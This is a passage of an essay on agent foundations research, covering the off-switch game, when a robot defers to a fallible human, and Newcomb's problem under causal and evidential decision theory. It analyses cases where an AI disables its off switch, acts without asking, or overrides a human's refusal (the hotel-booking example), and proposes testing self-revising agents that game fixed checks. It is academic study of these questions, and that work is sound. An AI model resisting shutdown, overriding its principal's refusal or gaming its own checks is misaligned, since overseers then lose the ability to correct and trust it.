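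Alex Altair (2025), who works in the field, tries to explain in *Agent foundations* why its researchers run so few experiments. Altair describes days spent reading mathematics, pacing about and trying to prove theorems, without ever thinking "what I need now is to run an experiment". Powerful agents don't exist yet, Altair argues, and existing AI models don't show the behaviour that the theory is about. Altair also thinks that people already know enough about agents from ordinary life, and lack only an understanding of what they know. The precedent is the theory of computation, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936 without experiments and before anyone had built a modern computer.

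One reader objected that people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and that computation may have been unusually easy to define neatly. The same reader noted that researchers can already study humans, as well as AI models that are cheap to test. If a theory of agents explains nothing about either, the reader asked, why expect it to be right about something more powerful? Another reader compared the field to string theory, which physicists can't test because the energies involved are out of reach.

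Altair answered that these critics had misunderstood the goal, which is a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After a little over three years of work, that theory isn't ready, and Altair worries constantly about whether the assumptions match reality. This is a fair answer at an early stage, but it is also a heuristic defence of the kind Musgrave described, and it depends on the later step being taken.

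There has been at least one small test. A researcher in the same discussion had predicted that language models with no special training would be fairly good at imitating AIXI's way of weighting programs, and reported that they apparently are, but called the evidence very loose. The test concerns how AIXI predicts and doesn't address its boundary with the world.

The complaint continued in 2026, when *agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* objected to turning loose ideas into exact mathematics before anyone has justified the assumptions. In the comments, someone who had given a talk on the field asked why its tools, many of them from about 2014, hadn't been tried on language models. If the mathematics applies to any agent, the commenter argued, researchers should be able to ask whether a particular model uses a particular decision theory. Another commenter replied that nobody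 can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and that an AI might invent successors very different from today's systems.

Altair's first reason has weakened since 2025. Genewein and colleagues describe AI systems that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafted fixes for them. These systems are capable agents by any ordinary standard, even if they are not the superintelligences that worry Altair most. Studying them won't settle what a superintelligence would do, but a general theory of agents ought to apply to them.

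They also make part of the successor problem testable. Moser and colleagues note that AI agents now propose changes to their own components, and that automatic checks determine whether those changes are accepted. An experimenter could let an agent revise itself through many rounds, with a fixed set of tests as the check, and separately measure its performance on tasks withheld from both the agent and the check. If the test score rose while the score on the withheld tasks fell, the experiment would have produced in a real machine the failure that Moser and colleagues constructed on paper.

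## What can be learned from perfectly rational humans and perfect predictors?

Theorists sometimes idealize the people around an agent as well as the agent itself. The off-switch game assumes a human who never makes a wrong decision, and philosophers often present Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is never wrong. Allowing for mistakes weakens the main result of the off-switch game but leaves Newcomb's problem almost unchanged.

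### A robot with an off switch

A robot with a fixed goal, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether this changes if the robot's goal is to do what is good for a human but it isn't sure what that is.

In their game, the robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff is whatever the action is worth to the human, or zero if the action doesn't happen. Only the human knows what the action is worth.

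Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 and probability 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting yields 2 on average, and switching off yields 0. A flawless human allows the action only when it is good, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10, or 6, on average. The robot gains 4 over acting by deferring because the human prevents the bad outcomes, which would otherwise lower the average by 0.4 × 10.

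Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better whenever it is unsure whether its action would be good or bad. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure gains a little by deferring.

Now let the human choose wrongly with probability *e*. Deferring then yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

If the human errs a tenth of the time, deferring yields 5 and is still clearly best. At *e* = 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts, deferring yields 2, the same as acting. Above that, the robot does better to act. When the good and bad outcomes are equally large, a robot that leans towards acting should defer as long as it thinks the human errs less often than the robot would by acting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues,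 2017) gives a general formula that also covers unequal outcomes and humans who are more likely to err in one direction.

So a robot that is 99 per cent sure the action is good stops deferring once *e* passes 0.01. If it is certain, deferring yields 10 × (1 − *e*) and acting yields 10, so any error makes deferring worse. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and remark that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But the probabilities in these calculations are the robot's beliefs, which can be wrong even when the robot is certain.

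Designers can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty gives the robot a stronger incentive to defer but, past a point, makes it less useful. They also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. With another source, the robot might disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

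### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the human's perfect reasoning but gave the AI information that the human lacks. In their main example, a person asks an AI to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The AI has code that suits one version, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

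| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The −5 is a crash. Not running the code is worth 0.

If the AI always asks, the person can't infer anything about the code from the request. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so the person agrees. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

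The AI can do better if it runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code. The person knows this policy, so they can infer that any request concerns 2.0 code, and they agree only if the computer runs 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 1.75. The AI therefore runs the 1.0 code without asking, even though the person reasons perfectly and has the same goal.

Giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the AI always asks before running code. When the person knows the whole number, the AI does best to run one kind of code without asking.

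The AI still defers if the human knows everything it knows, even when neither knows the whole situation. It also defers if it can first tell the human everything it has observed. In the file example, the AI would only have to say which version its code suits. The person would then run the code in the two good cases and refuse in the two bad ones, for an average of 2. But Garber and colleagues show that an AI that can communicate only some of what it has observed can defer less than one that can't communicate at all.

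### Humans who make mistakes, and robots that expect them to

A fixed error rate is a crude model of human fallibility, since people are more likely to confuse options that are nearly equal. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled this with a robot that learns a person's tastes from comparisons. In their running example, the person compares amounts of butter in a risotto and sometimes picks the worse of two, especially when the amounts are close.

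When a person's choices are noisy, a robot that is certain of their tastes never defers to them. An uncertain robot may defer, depending on how much it still has to learn and how noisy the choices are. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only a single best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred, as the theory predicts. The researchers concluded that even a rough representation of uncertainty is better than none.

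They also considered adding a penalty for asking. A robot with no uncertainty then won't defer even to a flawless human. In the ±10 example, asking a human who errs a tenth of the time gains 3, so the robot would stop asking if the penalty were more than 3.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, attacks the result more directly. Rob, a robot assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice a hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking a flawless Alice is worth 40.5, because there is a 90 per cent chance that she wants the hotel, in which case it is worth 45 on average. Asking therefore gains Rob only half a point. But Alice might misjudge what she wants, or Rob might mishear her. If Rob thinks the chance of getting a wrong answer is more than about 1.2 per cent, it does better to book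 without asking.

Letting Rob hear her answer before it decides doesn't help. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would book the hotel even after Alice refused. It would put the probability that her refusal was sincere at about 84 per cent, but it would expect to lose only 5 if she meant it and to gain 45 if she didn't.

Neth also questions whether a robot would always choose to learn what Alice prefers. The usual proof that free information never hurts requires an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. Exact revision is too hard to compute in general, so a realistic machine shouldn't be certain that it will manage it. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may also refuse free information because it might be misleading.

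Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore an unreliable Alice if Rob's starting beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to describe human preferences correctly, since the robot would defer if they got them wrong. If deference depends on the robot's starting beliefs about those preferences, the designers have to get the beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. This is a more serious problem for the game than the hotel example, in which Rob and Alice have little to lose.

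The assumption that the human is flawless is therefore essential for asking whether the robot will always defer, but not for asking whether uncertainty can give it a reason to defer. In the first example, the robot has such a reason as long as the human errs less than four times in ten. The human's decisions must still depend on whether the action is good. If the human tosses a coin instead, deferring yields 1 and acting yields 2.

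### Two boxes and a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In it, you face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes.

Yesterday a predictor studied you and guessed what you would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it guessed you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it guessed you would take both. Nothing you do now can change what is in the box. The predictor has played this game with many people and has nearly always been right.

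*Evidential decision theory* judges an option by what you could expect to have, given that you chose it. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever option you choose. Taking one box then has an expected value of $1,000,000*p*. Taking both has an expected value of

$1,000*p* + $1,001,000(1 − *p*) = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*p*.

Taking one box is better whenever *p* is above 0.5005, a figure that *Against Newcomb* (2025) quotes from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, use a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, which gives an expected payoff of $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. At 51 per cent, the figures are $510,000 and $491,000. The threshold is so low because the million is much larger than the thousand. If the opaque box could hold only $2,000, the predictor would have to be right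 more than 75 per cent of the time.

In *causal decision theory*, an option's value depends on what it would bring about. Let *m* be the probability that the million is already in the box. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000*m*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *m* is. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect this comparison, so taking both boxes is the better option under causal decision theory at every *p*.

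The dispute therefore doesn't require a perfect predictor, since one who is right nine times in ten raises the same disagreement. Perfection also adds a distraction. When *p* is exactly 1, nobody can walk away with $1,001,000, and people start to argue about whether you are free to choose at all.

Each side thinks its answer is obvious. One-boxers point out that they nearly always leave with a million, while two-boxers leave with a thousand. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a good argument for taking both boxes. A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted you to get as much money as possible would tell you to take both, whether it was empty or full. You already know what the friend would say, so you don't need the friend. One-boxers do end up richer, but people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, and buying the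 ticket didn't make them rich.

### What the dispute needs

The two theories disagree only when the prediction is correlated with your choice but not caused by it. If the predictor tosses a coin, *p* is 0.5, and taking both boxes is rational under both theories. If an assistant under the table empties the opaque box whenever you reach for both, your choice affects the contents, so under both theories it is rational to take only that box.

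Relaxing the assumption that you have no influence also matters much more than relaxing the predictor's accuracy. Suppose you assign probability *q* to your choice determining what is in the opaque box. Even by causal reasoning, taking only that box then gains you an expected $1,000,000*q* − $1,000 compared with taking both, so one box is better once *q* exceeds one in a thousand. The predictor, by contrast, can be wrong nearly half the time without changing either side's answer. Schmidtz and Wright similarly hold that someone who can't rule out influence has a reason to take only the opaque box.

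The same structure can arise without a predictor. In Schwarz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two partners in crime each choose whether to confess. Each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that partner goes free and the other gets eight years. Suppose you care only about your own sentence, and your partner thinks so much like you that you are 80 per cent confident you will both make the same choice. Your expected sentence is 2.4 years given that you stay silent and 4 years given that you confess, so evidential reasoning favours silence. But your choice doesn't affect your partner's, and confessing shortens your sentence whatever your partner does, so causal reasoning favours confessing.

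### Agents that others can read or copy

Some alignment theorists prefer *logical decision theory*, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its own decision procedure. *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that this output affects both the prediction and the choice, so the agent prefers to take one box. This is easiest to picture when the agent is a computer program, because a predictor could read its source code.

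Wyeth, who works on AIXI and tries to place that agent inside its world, doubts such cases matter much. He thinks agents almost never face an opponent who can read their code. The nearest human equivalent would be bargaining with a doctor who is scanning your brain. If exposed code did become a problem, he would rely mainly on ordinary security to keep the code secret.

The obvious reply is that people can copy and simulate programs. Anyone who has a program can run it on the same input and, if they also control its random choices, get the same output. A developer who tests a program before deciding how much access to give it is already predicting its later behaviour from earlier runs, and what the program does later can't change that decision.

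Wyeth has partly allowed for this. A predictor will usually have to run a program to find out what the program does. Wyeth tentatively suggests that a causal reasoner may then take one box anyway, because it can't tell whether it is the original or the simulated copy. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be either, and the copy cares how much the original wins. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million if the reasoner is the copy, and forgoes $1,000 if it is the original, so on average it gains $500,000 and loses $500.

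That answer works only if the agent can't distinguish a simulation from the real thing. An agent that can tell for certain faces the original problem again, and causal reasoning favours taking both boxes. Some predictors read a program without running it. Wyeth is probably right that these are rare, but they wouldn't have to be very accurate, because with these prizes 51 per cent accuracy is enough for the two theories to recommend different choices.

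### Rejecting the premise

People can also dismiss an unrealistic case too quickly. In a 2009 essay, the writer Scott Alexander described asking a friend whether a doctor may kill a healthy traveller to save ten patients who each need a different organ. The friend said no, because the patients' bodies would probably reject the organs. This objection is medically sound, but it doesn't address the moral question. So Alexander asked what the doctor should do in the "least convenient possible world", where every organ is a match.

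People who object that nobody could predict them that well avoid Newcomb's problem in the same way. Causal and evidential decision theory still disagree when the predictor is far less accurate, so anyone who makes this objection should say what they would do if the predictor were right 51 per cent of the time.

Rejecting the premise is fair when a conclusion about the real world depends on it. "No human is flawless" is a good objection to the claim that a real robot would always leave its off switch alone. But it doesn't do much against the claim that uncertainty can give a robot a reason to defer, because that claim still holds when the human makes mistakes.

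Someone who takes one box because they can't believe that their choice has no effect has a fair complaint too. They have answered a slightly different problem, in which causal reasoning may also recommend taking one box. It is reasonable to ask them to suppose that their choice has no effect, but their first answer doesn't show that they accept evidential decision theory.

Wyeth's complaint is about priorities. He can accept that Newcomb's problem has a right answer and still think designers should work on something else, and how often such cases occur is relevant to that choice. Alexander's friend would also have had a point if the question had been how to run a transplant ward.
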